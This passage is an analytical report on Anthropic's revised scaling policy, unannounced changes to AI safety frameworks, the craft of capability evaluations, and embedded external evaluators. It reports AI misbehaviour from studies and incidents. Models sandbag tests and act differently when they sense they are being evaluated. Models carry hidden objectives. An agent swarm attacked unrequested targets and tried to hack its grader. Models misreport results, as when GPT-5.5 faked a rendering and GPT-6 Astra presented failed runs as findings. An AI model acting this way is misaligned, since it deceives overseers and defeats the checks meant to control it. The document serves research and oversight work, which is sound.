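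The effect on security was less straightforward. To meet ASL-3, Anthropic concentrated on a few measures, especially limits on how fast data can leave its systems, which make it harder to steal something as large as a model's weights. Karnofsky considers these limits a reasonable bet, but he worries that the company neglected many small, unglamorous improvements that would have protected it against a wider range of attacks. He accepts some of the blame because he himself had emphasized protecting the weights. This is a kind of diversion, although the effort went to more conspicuous security measures rather than to documents.

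He also warns that complying with such a policy can keep the employees who care most about safety from what should be their top priorities, because they often do the work it creates. He gives no figures for the time they lost, so it is unclear how serious the problem was.

In 2024, a fixed deadline conflicted with skilled work. The policy called for evaluations every three months, and Anthropic finished one round three days late, saying the extra days let its testers improve their elicitation. It then changed the interval to six months so that testers would not have to rush. But the same review found that some evaluations had left out basic elicitation techniques, such as having the model reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. The testers apparently needed more time for the difficult parts of the job, but a simple checklist might have caught these omissions.

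The most serious problem was that the commitments put pressure on the judgments they depended on. People at Anthropic generally understood the next levels to require protecting model weights from state-backed hackers. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to do this within about two years without halting or nearly halting AI development. Declaring that a model had crossed the relevant threshold could therefore have badly damaged the company. He describes "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that models lacked the dangerous abilities or that the safeguards were on track.

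Karnofsky does not think Anthropic made any unreasonable calls. If he is right, his account shows that there was an incentive to game the thresholds, but not that anyone did. Close to a threshold, though, a reasonable person could decide either way, so a biased decision might look like an honest one. The hypothetical researcher who distrusts her model's low hacking score would have been in an awkward position, because a doubt she could not fully explain might have led to a pause of a year or more. Karnofsky's admission that the incentive existed embarrasses his employer, which makes it more believable, although it also supports his case for the new policy.

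Nothing in his account suggests atrophy. The old policy lasted less than three years, and he thinks the work on jailbreaks built abilities the company will need later.

### The case against letting go

Newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz makes the fullest case against the change in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He objects that people relied on the promise. Oliver Habryka, a longtime critic of the company, says employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy tied Anthropic to the mast, like Ulysses. One of them publicly scolded a skeptic for doubting that the conditions for a pause were clear. Mowshowitz still does not want Anthropic to follow a bad plan merely because it said it would, and he is glad that it admitted the truth before it had to break its word.

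Drake Thomas, another Anthropic employee, agrees that staff, including himself, made the commitments sound more ironclad than they turned out to be, and that the policy played some role in recruiting people who cared about safety. He still prefers the new version. He thinks the original approach set the wrong priorities and reduced risk very little.

The objection is that a promise adds nothing if the company can reconsider it once the safeguard becomes burdensome. A company will adopt an easy safeguard whether or not it has promised to, so a promise makes a difference only when the company would rather not have the safeguard. Mowshowitz concludes that there are now "no commitments, only statements of intent."

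Mowshowitz also thinks Karnofsky misreads the public anger. Karnofsky regrets that outsiders treated the policy as sacred, which made it hard to fix, and takes this as a reason to promise less. Mowshowitz answers that anger at a broken promise was the only thing enforcing it. He expects the change to make other companies less willing to make sacrifices for safety and to strengthen those who want to race ahead regardless.

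Chris Painter of METR raised a related worry. Crossing a threshold can force a decision. Without thresholds, he said, danger might rise slowly, with no single moment that sets off an alarm.

Karnofsky's evidence also supports a different remedy. Anthropic's staff felt pressure because the people deciding whether a model had crossed a threshold worked for the company that would be penalized if it had. Anthropic removed the penalty, but it could have kept it and given the decision to someone with no stake in the outcome. This would have been hard, since few outsiders know enough to make the decision, and it would not have made the required safeguards easier to achieve. But it would have dealt with the bias without weakening the commitment.

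The new policy leaves most of the judging to Anthropic. Williams and Freund warn that the company will be "grading its own homework," because it sets its goals, assesses its progress and decides what to redact. For example, one goal in Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* was to be as good at finding jailbreaks as all the outsiders in its reward program for finding them. Anthropic marked this goal complete on October 6, 2026, almost three months early. It may well have met the goal, but it chose the test and compared the two sets of results itself.

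Anthropic must get outside review of a risk report only if the report covers a model that the company believes has passed the threshold for automated research. Even then, review is mandatory only if the company's officers or overseers consider the public version heavily redacted. Since April 2026 the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, has also been able to request a review, and it must approve the reviewers. This power is a real check, though the Trust doesn't have to use it.

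Williams and Freund were rather negative about the new policy at first but became more positive. They say Anthropic could have kept the pause commitment and actually paused, kept it and used the escape clause when the time came, or dropped it and explained why. They prefer the last, partly because they had never thought a pause likely. The escape clause would also have given the company a reason to argue that it was adding only a little to the world's risk, even when it was adding a lot.

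Williams and Freund also value the risk reports, which cover some models that Anthropic uses internally and give its reasons for going ahead. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026), for example, includes a section on its own limitations and lists changes to the policy since the last report. Williams and Freund mainly fear that other companies will copy the weaker commitments without the reports. They would have liked more promises that place little burden on the company, such as minimum staffing for the roadmap's goals or a board vote before the release of very capable models.

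Their preference is reasonable if a real pause was never going to happen. But whether to pause was Anthropic's decision, and its critics object to that decision. Karnofsky replies that a lone pause would mostly have helped less cautious rivals, though neither side can show what those rivals would have done.

### Two early tests

In November 2026 Anthropic declared in a filing to American financial regulators that it had met its threshold for automated research. Anthropic cited what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, according to the filing as quoted in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026). Under the new policy, reaching this threshold commits Anthropic to ambitious security projects, thorough records of its AI development and outside review of its progress, but not to a pause. The declaration fits Karnofsky's prediction that a company will be more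 candid about its models when candor has milder consequences for it.

One declaration is weak evidence, and Anthropic may have made it late. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the risk was low in mid-July but finds it plausible that the company had crossed the threshold by then.

Mowshowitz's other test was about pausing. He promised to admit he was wrong if Anthropic ever paused for an extended period at a significant cost to itself. On November 30, chief executive Dario Amodei (2026) announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic would halt the general release of new advanced models. The halt is meant to let safety and security measures keep up with the technology, according to Eadicicco (2026) in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. It is too early to know whether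 it will last long enough, or cost enough, to meet Mowshowitz's test. Amodei presents the company's steps as voluntary, which suggests that Anthropic can hold back without a rule forcing it to, but also that it can resume releases whenever it likes.

### Changes that nobody announced

If a company is free to revise its commitments, outsiders need to be able to see what it changes. In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) measured how often they can. The study covers every public version Zhu could find of twelve AI developers' safety frameworks, along with what each developer published about its revisions. Seven of the developers had more than one labeled version. Zhu traced 710 commitments across twelve pairs of consecutive versions and marked each as kept, strengthened, weakened, removed, moved elsewhere or new.

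A change counted as material if it affected who had a duty, what the duty covered, what triggered it, how firm it was, what the company would disclose or what would follow from a result. Zhu then considered whether someone reading only the developer's account of the revision would learn of the change. One Google DeepMind threshold, for example, had applied to AI that substantially sped up research, such as by doubling its pace, compared with 2020 to 2024 rates. The new version mentioned only "historical rates" and dropped the example of doubling. In its announcement, the company said it had "sharpened" its capability levels.

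For eight of the twelve pairs, the developer had published some account of the revision. These pairs contained 392 material changes.

| What a reader of the account would learn | Changes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| What changed, and in which direction | 140 | 36% |
| Which commitment or type of commitment changed, but not how | 134 | 34% |
| Nothing about the change | 118 | 30% |

Companies failed to clearly announce 64 percent of the changes, including the 30 percent of all changes that they did not mention at all.

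Across all twelve pairs, 230 of the 306 material changes to existing commitments, or 75 percent, weakened, removed or relocated them. Including the 173 new commitments lowers that share to 48 percent (230 of 479). Companies failed to clearly announce 70 percent of weakenings, compared with 52 percent of strengthenings. Zhu does not infer that anyone meant to hide the weakenings, since the people who write the announcements may just be enthusiastic about what is new.

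Anthropic has published marked-up copies showing every edit for five revisions of its policy, but not for version 3.0, the largest, which made 86 material changes. It did not clearly announce 58 of those changes and did not mention 27 at all, including the removal of a promise to keep a list of abilities that might require stronger safeguards. The company had explained at length why it was loosening its commitments, but readers could not tell from the explanation which ones it had loosened.

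These figures rely heavily on Claude, which is made by one of the companies in the study. One Claude model helped with the first round of coding, and other runs and versions of Claude did the reliability checks. No person other than Zhu coded the changes independently. On whether a company had announced a change, two of the checking models' agreement with Zhu was 0.59 and 0.60 on a standard scale, below the 0.667 that researchers usually require even for tentative conclusions. They mostly disagreed about whether a change was clearly or only partly announced, so the 30 percent figure is more trustworthy than the 64 percent figure. The strict share also falls to 49 percent when counted by section instead of by commitment. Nobody has made the same measurement for other regulated industries, so it is unclear whether AI companies are unusual.

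None of this shows whether the companies became less safe. To get better tests, Anthropic lengthened the interval between evaluations from three months to six, which would presumably count as a weakening. Williams and Freund point out that version 3.0 lowered none of the protections already in place. A company's testers could also grow careless without any change to its framework.

The study shows that an outsider who trusts a company's summary may be holding it to promises it has already dropped. Similarly, an auditor who reads only the latest version will treat each unannounced change as the normal standard. California requires companies to justify material changes, but this does not fully solve the problem, since a company can explain why it revised a framework without listing what it revised.

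Zhu proposes that developers list every material change and its direction. A marked-up copy would meet much of this requirement. When Anthropic moved from version 3.0 to 3.1, its marked-up copy showed all five material changes, while its written summaries left out two. The requirement would not dictate how safety staff test a model or judge the result. Anthropic could still revise any commitment it thought mistaken, but its critics would know which one it had changed.

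## Testing AI models: how much depends on unwritten skill

Anthropic's policy and the frameworks that governments now require all depend on tests of what a model can do, called evaluations. An evaluation has roughly five steps: the company chooses a threat, builds tasks that represent it, gets the model to show its full ability (elicitation), scores the attempts and interprets the result. A framework can specify the test and the limit, but it leaves most of the choices within these steps to the testers, and those choices can change whether a model scores above or below the limit.

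### Choosing a threat and building tasks

A company testing a model for hacking risks has to decide which kind of hacking worries it most. A model that helps a beginner write a crude virus poses a different danger from one that hacks a bank by itself, and a test for one may miss the other. The company can't wait for an attack to find out which danger matters more, so it relies on a few experts' sense of how attackers work.

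The tasks then have to resemble the real situation, which takes knowledge of that situation as well as of AI. Britain's AI Security Institute tested whether 23 models would admit to being AI when the person talking to them was unsure. It found that only 31 percent of people asked directly. Others asked "Are you married?" or requested a cupcake recipe. People in dating scenarios were much less likely to ask outright, presumably because the question might offend a real match. The institute also found that machine-generated questions were far less varied than people's. The wording and setting of a question affected the models' honesty more than the choice of model did, so a tester who wrote a hundred versions of "Are you an AI?" would have learned little about how these models behave on a dating site.

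Tasks also become less useful as tests once they are public, because developers can train on them or on similar ones. Mercor, which sells evaluation data and so has a commercial interest in showing this, lists five models' scores on a public set of office tasks and on its own extended version. Claude Fable 5 scored lowest on the public tasks (78.6 percent) and highest on the extended ones (65.3 percent). Harder tasks would explain why every score fell, but they don't so easily explain why the order changed.

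Some flaws in a test are easier to notice than to define. In 2025, evaluators tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 for political flattery, and the model guessed that it was being tested and asked them to be honest about it. Fortune (2025) reports that the evaluators called the test "somewhat clumsy." An experienced tester might have noticed the clumsiness beforehand, but a rule against it would be hard to write.

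### One model, two findings

Elicitation probably depends more on skill than any other step does. Suppose a company's framework sets a limit of 50 percent on a test of 50 hacking tasks. One tester runs the test with the default prompt, and the model solves 15 tasks.

A second tester reads the 35 failures. In 12 of them the model stopped after one failed command, in 8 it ran out of time, and in the other 15 it clearly had no workable approach. She tells the model to keep trying, doubles the time limit and has it check its own work. The model then solves 15 of the 20 tasks in the first two groups.

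| | First tester | Second tester |
|---|---|---|
| Method | Default prompt | Reads the failures, then changes the instructions and time limit |
| Tasks solved | 15 of 50 | 30 of 50 |
| Score | 30% | 60% |
| Finding | Under the limit of 50% | Over the limit of 50% |
| Complied with the framework? | Yes | Yes |

Ordinary statistics would not show a problem with the first result. The usual 95 percent confidence interval runs from 17 to 43 percent (0.30 ± 1.96 × √(0.3 × 0.7 / 50)), well below the limit. But this interval accounts only for chance in which tasks were sampled, not for ability that the tester failed to bring out. A safety margin like the one the EU Code requires would help if it were at least 20 points, but to choose its size, someone has to estimate how much ability the company's testers usually miss.

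The second tester could also give the model too much help. If she gave it a hint for each task, the score of 60 would partly measure her own knowledge of hacking. She has to decide how much help a real attacker could give, and two good testers might disagree about that.

Researchers have measured gaps of this kind in models whose hidden ability they already know. They train a model to answer correctly when the prompt contains a password and badly when it doesn't, then test which methods recover the ability without the password. This imitates sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms on a test. Le, Tan and Williams-King did this with eleven small and medium-sized models in *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (2026). Their method finds a direction along which the model's internal activity differs between honest and sandbagged answers,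 then sets the activity along that direction to its value in honest answers. This recovered 94 to 101 percent of the hidden ability.

A closely related method, which pushes the model's internal values in a similar direction, often recovers none of the lost accuracy. Le and colleagues explain that accuracy stays at the sandbagged level until the internal value comes close to the honest one, then rises. A tester who stopped after a small push brought no improvement would wrongly conclude that the model was not sandbagging. The right direction also depends on whether prompting, fine-tuning or reinforcement learning caused the sandbagging, which a tester may not know.

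Fine-tuning, here training the model a little more on correct answers, is less delicate. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) describes it as the most widely adopted method and a strong one, since it recovers hidden ability from a few examples. A company could therefore write "fine-tune the model before testing it" into its framework and gain much of the second tester's advantage. But somebody still has to supply the correct answers, and few people can do that for the most dangerous tasks. Also, researchers put the lock in the password-locked models, so a model that underperforms for some other reason may not respond to fine-tuning in the same way.

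Time also limits what a tester can try. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reports that outside evaluators had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

### Scoring by machine and by hand

Scoring a multiple-choice test takes almost no judgment. The research group Epoch AI compared companies' own results on a difficult science quiz with those from its own runs. Google's figure for Gemini 2.5 Pro was 86.4 percent and Epoch's was 84.8, a difference well within the range of chance. Results like this one count against the claim that all AI testing is a craft.

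Open-ended work is much harder to score. The Remote Labor Index consists of real freelance projects, such as redesigning a ring or animating an advertisement, and human judges decide whether a client would accept the AI's version. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* describes an attempt to replace the judges with an AI agent. The agent's developers calibrated it on older models to match the human acceptance rate, then tried it on two new models.

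| Model | Accepted by human judges | Accepted by the AI judge |
|---|---|---|
| Older models, used for calibration | 3.3% | About 3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | 17.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 18.8% |

The AI judge still ranked the models in nearly the right order, so it would be useful for tracking progress but dangerous for checking a fixed limit. With a limit of 10 percent, it would have placed both new models above the limit when human judges placed them below it. For one architecture project, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to fake an attractive picture of a bathroom, while its 3D model was a crude, untextured block. A judge has to open the 3D file to discover this, and AI agents are still poor at operating 3D software.

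Written criteria can narrow the gap on simpler material. RAND tested several ways of having AI models grade text, including essays and answers about biology. The method that used a single rubric reduced the average error by 9 to 25 percentage points, more than the complicated alternatives did, and in several cases graded at least as accurately as human nonexperts. However, a company would want a biologist to judge whether a model's instructions for a pathogen would work.

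Epoch AI has the clearest evidence of what a summary score can leave out. Its Capabilities Index combines results from many benchmarks into one number, and Epoch estimates each benchmark's difficulty statistically. To see whether the index reflected real work, Epoch's researchers also gave six models 11 tasks from their own jobs, such as designing a graphic or planning an experiment. Each model received roughly the information a new employee would get and had one attempt per task (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*).

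In October 2026, GPT-6 Astra was three points ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 on the index, but both met 65 percent of the criteria that Epoch would apply to an employee's work. By November, their successors, GPT-6.2 Astra and Fable 5.2, were roughly tied on the index, but when graded by hand, Fable 5.2 scored 82 percent and GPT-6.2 Astra scored 65 percent. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of the six models met Epoch's standard for its staff.

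Eleven tasks with one attempt each is a small sample, so some of the 17 points may be luck. The answer also depends on which field's work a model is asked to do. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) used 206 tasks from fields such as chip design, law and cybersecurity, and ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first. An index can also hide large differences by averaging scores. When GPT-6 Astra first topped Epoch's index, it led in mathematics but trailed Fable 5.1 in software engineering (Lee, *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*). The index wasn't wrong, but a regulator who saw only the tie in November would not have known that one model was much better at some kinds of work.

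Epoch's graders had also written down what they expect from an employee, but it still took someone familiar with the work to see whether a model had met those expectations.

### Models that recognize the test

A correct score can still mislead if the model behaves differently outside the test. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) reports an experiment on OpenAI's o3, which sometimes wrote in its reasoning that it was probably being tested. When researchers removed such remarks, its rate of covert, forbidden actions rose from 13.2 to 24.2 percent, and when they inserted such remarks, the rate fell from 24.5 to 18.6 percent.

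Reading a model's reasoning is a less reliable way to notice that it is aware of being tested than it used to be. In Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic found written signs of test awareness 0.8 percent of the time, but by examining the model's internal activity, it found unwritten awareness 6.5 percent of the time. A tester skilled at spotting the written remarks would have missed most of these cases.

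Models can also react to the person asking. In August 2026, the nonprofit lab Transluce published *User awareness in frontier models*, in which Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues gave Claude the same questions under 280 user identities. These were 70 famous people in AI, 70 invented people with the same employers, 70 celebrities from other fields and 70 ordinary Americans. They gave the model an email address and a short note about the user's background, then asked it to predict its own behavior in ethical dilemmas, estimate its chance of solving hard problems, grade answers and respond to borderline requests.

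With famous AI people, Claude was 1.4 percentage points less confident that it would act as it had said, and it graded slightly more harshly. Some individuals had much larger effects. With Amanda Askell, who leads the training of Claude's character at Anthropic, its confidence fell by 5 points, and it was 7.3 points less likely to treat her borderline requests as suspicious. The five identities with the largest overall effects were all safety researchers, who made up only 23 of the 280 identities. When Zhong and colleagues tried Askell's name on 24 models from six families, confidence fell in 22, and the drop was statistically significant in 16.

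The study found nothing obviously harmful. But many evaluations use made-up names and companies, so they would miss behavior that depends on a real person's identity. The result is also a problem for anyone who defends testers' intuition, because a well-known safety researcher may have spent three years learning how models behave toward people like them rather than toward other users.

Older models often mentioned the user's identity in their reasoning. GLM-4.6 did so in 64 percent of cases. The latest GPT and Claude models do so in under 3 percent, though Gemini 3.5 Flash still does in 63 percent. *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* (Krywko, 2026) quotes Jacob Steinhardt, the head of Transluce, as saying, "We don't really know how to solve it as a field." Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who audits AI companies, suggests sampling a model's behavior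 when it doesn't detect that anyone is watching. Steinhardt objects that random samples of ordinary use won't reveal new problems before they happen.

A tester who finds an alarming transcript therefore has to guess whether a similar situation could plausibly come up in real use and whether the model would behave the same way there, according to an Anthropic post on finding failures in its models. Anthropic also warns against comparing failure rates between models after a directed search, since a model may look safer only because nobody found the version of the scenario that would make it fail.

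### Writing the craft down

Much of this skill is relational, in Harry Collins's sense, and people have begun to write it down. METR's *Guidelines for capability elicitation* (2024) tells testers to examine a model's failures and separate the spurious ones, which better instructions or tools would probably fix, from the real ones. The second tester in the invented example did this. A beginner can learn from the guide that the distinction exists and what to look for, but she still has to decide which kind of failure she is seeing.

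Developers can build some of this knowledge into software. The Center for AI Safety noticed that AI agents tend to overrate their own work, so it added a second agent that inspects each result as a demanding client would and sends it back for revision. This improved the results, and nobody has to remember to do it. The Center also had to decide when to stop, since a tester can always try one more thing. It set limits of 24 hours and usually $50 per project. Those limits are easy to write into a rule, but nobody can show that a model would have done no better with $500.

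Automating the whole job requires a way to check the result, so researchers plant flaws in models and see who finds them. In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a model to do whatever it believed the scoring program used in its training would reward, even when users would not want it. Four teams then investigated the model, knowing that something was wrong but not what. Three found the hidden objective. The fourth, which could chat with the model but had no access to its weights or training data, did not.

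Anthropic later gave the same problem to an AI agent and reported the results in *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025). A single agent found the answer in 13 percent of attempts. The rate rose to 42 percent when another program pooled the findings of many agents working in parallel. Models have improved a great deal since then, so today's agents would probably do better. The comparison with people is also rough, because four teams are too few to give a meaningful success rate.

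*AuditBench* (2026) extended this approach to 56 models with planted behaviors, such as a secret political loyalty. Some tools that worked well on their own did not help an AI agent that was free to choose how to use them. Similarly, the bomb designers' programs were of limited use to anyone without a feel for when to trust them.

An automated detector can share the blind spots of the model it checks. An activation oracle is a model trained to answer questions about another model's internal activity. MINT Research's *Alignment and Control* (2026) summarizes an experiment in which researchers built oracles from two models, one fixated on Italian food and the other on military submarines. Each oracle detected the other model's fixation but often missed its own. If a company builds its detector from the model it wants to check, the detector may treat the flaw as normal, as the Nimrod's mechanics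 came to treat fuel leaks.

In one of the Epoch tests, an AI did an evaluator's job badly. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes how GPT-6 Astra ran a small experiment on other models but gave them too little room to write their answers, so 22 percent of the runs produced no answer. GPT-6 Astra then reported these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. The first tester in the invented example made the same mistake, and a regulator could not have detected it by reading either report.

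These efforts have captured a useful part of the skill, mainly knowing what to try and the patience to try it all, but much less of the ability to tell when a result is an artifact of the test.

### When to trust a tester's intuition

The psychologist Gary Klein admired the fire commanders he had studied, who often made good decisions without consciously comparing options. Daniel Kahneman, also a psychologist, had spent decades documenting errors of judgment. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), the two agreed that an expert's intuition deserves trust under two conditions. The environment must be regular enough to contain cues that predict what will happen, and the expert must have had a chance to learn those cues from prompt feedback. They also agreed that an expert's confidence is a poor sign of whether she is right.

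Experts with long experience often do no better than a simple formula. The psychologist Paul Meehl argued this in *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), which compared expert judgment with formulas for predicting, for example, whether a patient would recover or a prisoner would reoffend. *Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) pooled 136 such studies. Formulas were about 10 percent more accurate on average. They were clearly more accurate than the experts in a third to nearly half of the studies, depending on the analysis, and clearly less accurate in only 6 to 16 percent.

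Meehl accepted that people should sometimes overrule a formula. If it predicts that a man will go to the movies tonight, anyone who knows that he has just broken his leg should ignore it. The hypothetical researcher who distrusts her model's low hacking score may have noticed a similar exception, since the model quit after one failed command and earlier versions never did. But people see such exceptions too often, which is one reason formulas predict better than they do.

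Her judgment about whether a model is really trying comes fairly close to meeting Kahneman and Klein's conditions. She can change the instructions, rerun the task and see within minutes whether the model does better, and she can do this hundreds of times a month. There may also be regularities for her to learn. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) argues that an AI assistant behaves like a character the model has learned to simulate, so it makes sense to reason about it somewhat as we would about a person. If that is right, her sense that an attempt looks halfhearted draws on a lifetime of watching people.

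But the regularities are patchy. Mercor (2026) found that a model might search carefully for information in one run and not search at all in the next. Even the most consistent model in that test, GPT-6 Astra, solved only 56.3 percent of the tasks on all four tries. A tester who reads one attempt per task could easily mistake this variation for a pattern. Patterns may not carry over between models either. Askell's name had one of the largest effects on Claude, but it ranked 45th when Zhong and colleagues repeated the study on GLM-5.2. New versions also arrive every few months and can make old cues obsolete, as the warming climate did with the foresters' yield tables.

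When the researcher suspects hidden ability, she also gets clear feedback only if she finds it. If she doesn't, either the model had none or she didn't look hard enough, and she can't tell which. Models with planted flaws fix this, because somebody knows what is there to find, but only for the kinds of flaw people have thought to plant.

Judging whether a model will contribute to a catastrophe meets neither condition. If one in 100 approvals led to a disaster, a tester who had approved 60 models would still have about a 55% chance of having had no disasters (0.99⁶⁰ ≈ 0.55).

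Formulas don't help here, because the ones that beat Meehl's clinicians were built from large numbers of known outcomes, and there are none for AI catastrophes. The 50 percent limit in the invented example is an expert guess that nobody has checked, even though it looks more objective than the tester's doubt, which the company could check that afternoon.

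## Evaluators working inside AI companies

A company can check a tester's doubt in an afternoon, but a regulator who sees only the report won't know the doubt existed. In the second half of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI began letting outside evaluators work inside the companies, where they could question the people who build and test the models. The first major result came in November, when METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. METR had seen far more than outsiders usually do, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative before the report was published.

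### The case for moving in

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) called on AI companies to slow down so that safety work could keep up. He also pledged to give outside evaluators permanent access to Anthropic's safety practices, according to *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company* (Nolan, 2026). Anthropic's model cards and risk reports already ran to hundreds of pages, but Anthropic wrote them itself. *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models* (Ball, 2026) quotes Amodei's admission that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit."

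Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that outsiders have also tested models too late. They usually tested the final version shortly before release, but a model can do harm while its developer is still training it or using it internally. The problem in the OpenAI–Hugging Face incident arose long before there was a final version to test. A swarm of AI agents attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the program grading them.

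Apollo Research also notes that many risks depend as much on the procedures and norms around a model as on the model itself. This is the best reason to think that an auditor needs to talk to staff more than to read documents. A company's manual can require staff to investigate alarming behavior, but the staff know whether they do. Anyone who had asked a Nimrod pilot about the hot duct would have learned that the safety case was wrong.

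An embedded evaluator could similarly ask the hypothetical researcher whether she believes her model's score of 12 percent, then read the model's attempts with her. If Harry Collins is right that people acquire collective tacit knowledge by taking part in a community's life, the evaluator might even pick up some of her skill. The bomb designers needed about five years to acquire theirs, but an experienced evaluator would not start as a beginner.

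A good reader can still learn a lot from documents. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's February risk report, also drawing on some non-public material. It found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer in a staff survey as a "no," and that the survey was too small and its questions too coarse to provide much evidence about risk. METR agreed that the risk was very low, but only because of later evidence, including its own tests. It did all this from outside Anthropic, though it depended on the company to decide what to send.

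### What the companies agreed to

As recently as September, METR had fairly limited access to a new Anthropic model. For its evaluation of Claude Mythos 5.1, METR received scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire, one staff interview and ten business days to run its own tests (METR, 2026). The work was unpaid. METR drafted the summary, Anthropic could review and edit it, and METR approved the final text.

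On October 15, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a METR team had begun receiving "employee-like access." 春夏冬 (2026) reports in a Japanese news article, *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*, that the team's six members got company computers, a place to work, and nearly the same access to internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic cannot veto publication of METR's risk analysis. Anthropic also works with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, and holds that evaluators should not own shares in the company they evaluate.

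OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised "employee level" access too. On November 16 the company announced agreements with four assessors: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* sets out protocols for the assessors' working environment, their discussions with employees, disputes, conflicts of interest and publication.

The agreements are narrower than Altman's promise. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a six-person team that will spend four months at OpenAI with "scoped rules of access." They will investigate whether models try to undermine the controls on themselves or their successors. They will check whether training encourages such behavior, whether tests can bring it out, whether it happens when OpenAI uses the models internally, and whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind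 it. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's own tests for behavior such as deception and manipulation.

OpenAI presents its new AI safety program as fulfilling the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged only to work with independent outside auditors or evaluators. NPR, in *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), judges the program much more restrictive than the pledge. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, agrees, but welcomes that OpenAI chose credible partners without being forced to.

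A narrow scope can be useful because six weeks may be enough to examine one set of tests properly. But much of the value of being inside a company comes from hearing things that nobody thought to put on the agenda, and an assessor with a fixed scope may be unable to follow up a surprising remark if that means asking another department.

### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) assessed how much AI was speeding up the development of better AI. METR staff worked at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Their effort was equivalent to about two and a half people working full time. They held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and the use of AI.

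The work started a month before Amodei's pledge, so it doesn't fully test the October terms. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models.

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025. It would not have been surprised if the true multiple were near 1.3 or 3.

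The main published evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR estimates that since October 2025 the company's score has risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its models' abilities, which would exaggerate the later rise, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals'.

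These figures cannot settle whether Anthropic had passed its own threshold for automated research. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) explains that a doubled pace counts only if AI is plausibly the cause, and that the pace is measured against the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research. A twofold speedup lies well inside METR's interval, so the true pace could be above or below the threshold. Whether AI was the cause depends on what was happening inside the company, and on that question METR relied much more on evidence the public can't see.

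| METR's finding | What it rests on | What a reader gets |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark scores are rising about 1.9 times as fast | Anthropic's index, including unreleased models | The estimate, its range and the alternatives |
| AI causes perhaps 80 percent of the current speedup | METR's judgment of the internal evidence | The estimate, without the reasons |
| No obvious bottleneck will stop further acceleration over the next year | Internal measures and forecasts | The conclusion, without the analysis |
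| AI cannot yet make highly significant contributions alone to the most important parts of training | Partly what researchers told METR | A summary, with their remark that there are "signs of life" |

Outsiders can use a published number in their own analyses. Cotra, who works at METR but not on this project, used the doubling to estimate how much AI must be helping individual researchers. Suppose better software normally provides 60 percent of Anthropic's progress and more training compute provides the other 40. To double the total without extra computing power, software's contribution has to grow from 60 to 160, a factor of about 2.7. If software progress depends equally on researchers' labor and on computing power for experiments, labor has to become about seven times as productive (2.7² ≈ 7).

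Cotra's own range is four to nine times, which she raises to about ten because easy improvements run out. Anthropic's staff informally report about twelve. The agreement is encouraging, though METR had warned in May that people find it hard to answer such surveys accurately.

Outsiders can also object, as Tadepalli (2026) does in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*. Tadepalli thinks METR gave AI too much credit. If AI made researchers more productive, Anthropic would have a strong reason to give them more computing power for experiments, and some of the speedup would come from the added compute. Tadepalli uses a formula in which software progress is proportional to labor^0.55 × compute^0.45. Doubling both doubles the rate of progress, but doubling labor alone raises it by only 46 percent (2^0.55 ≈ 1.46). On this view, AI accounts for less than half of the acceleration.

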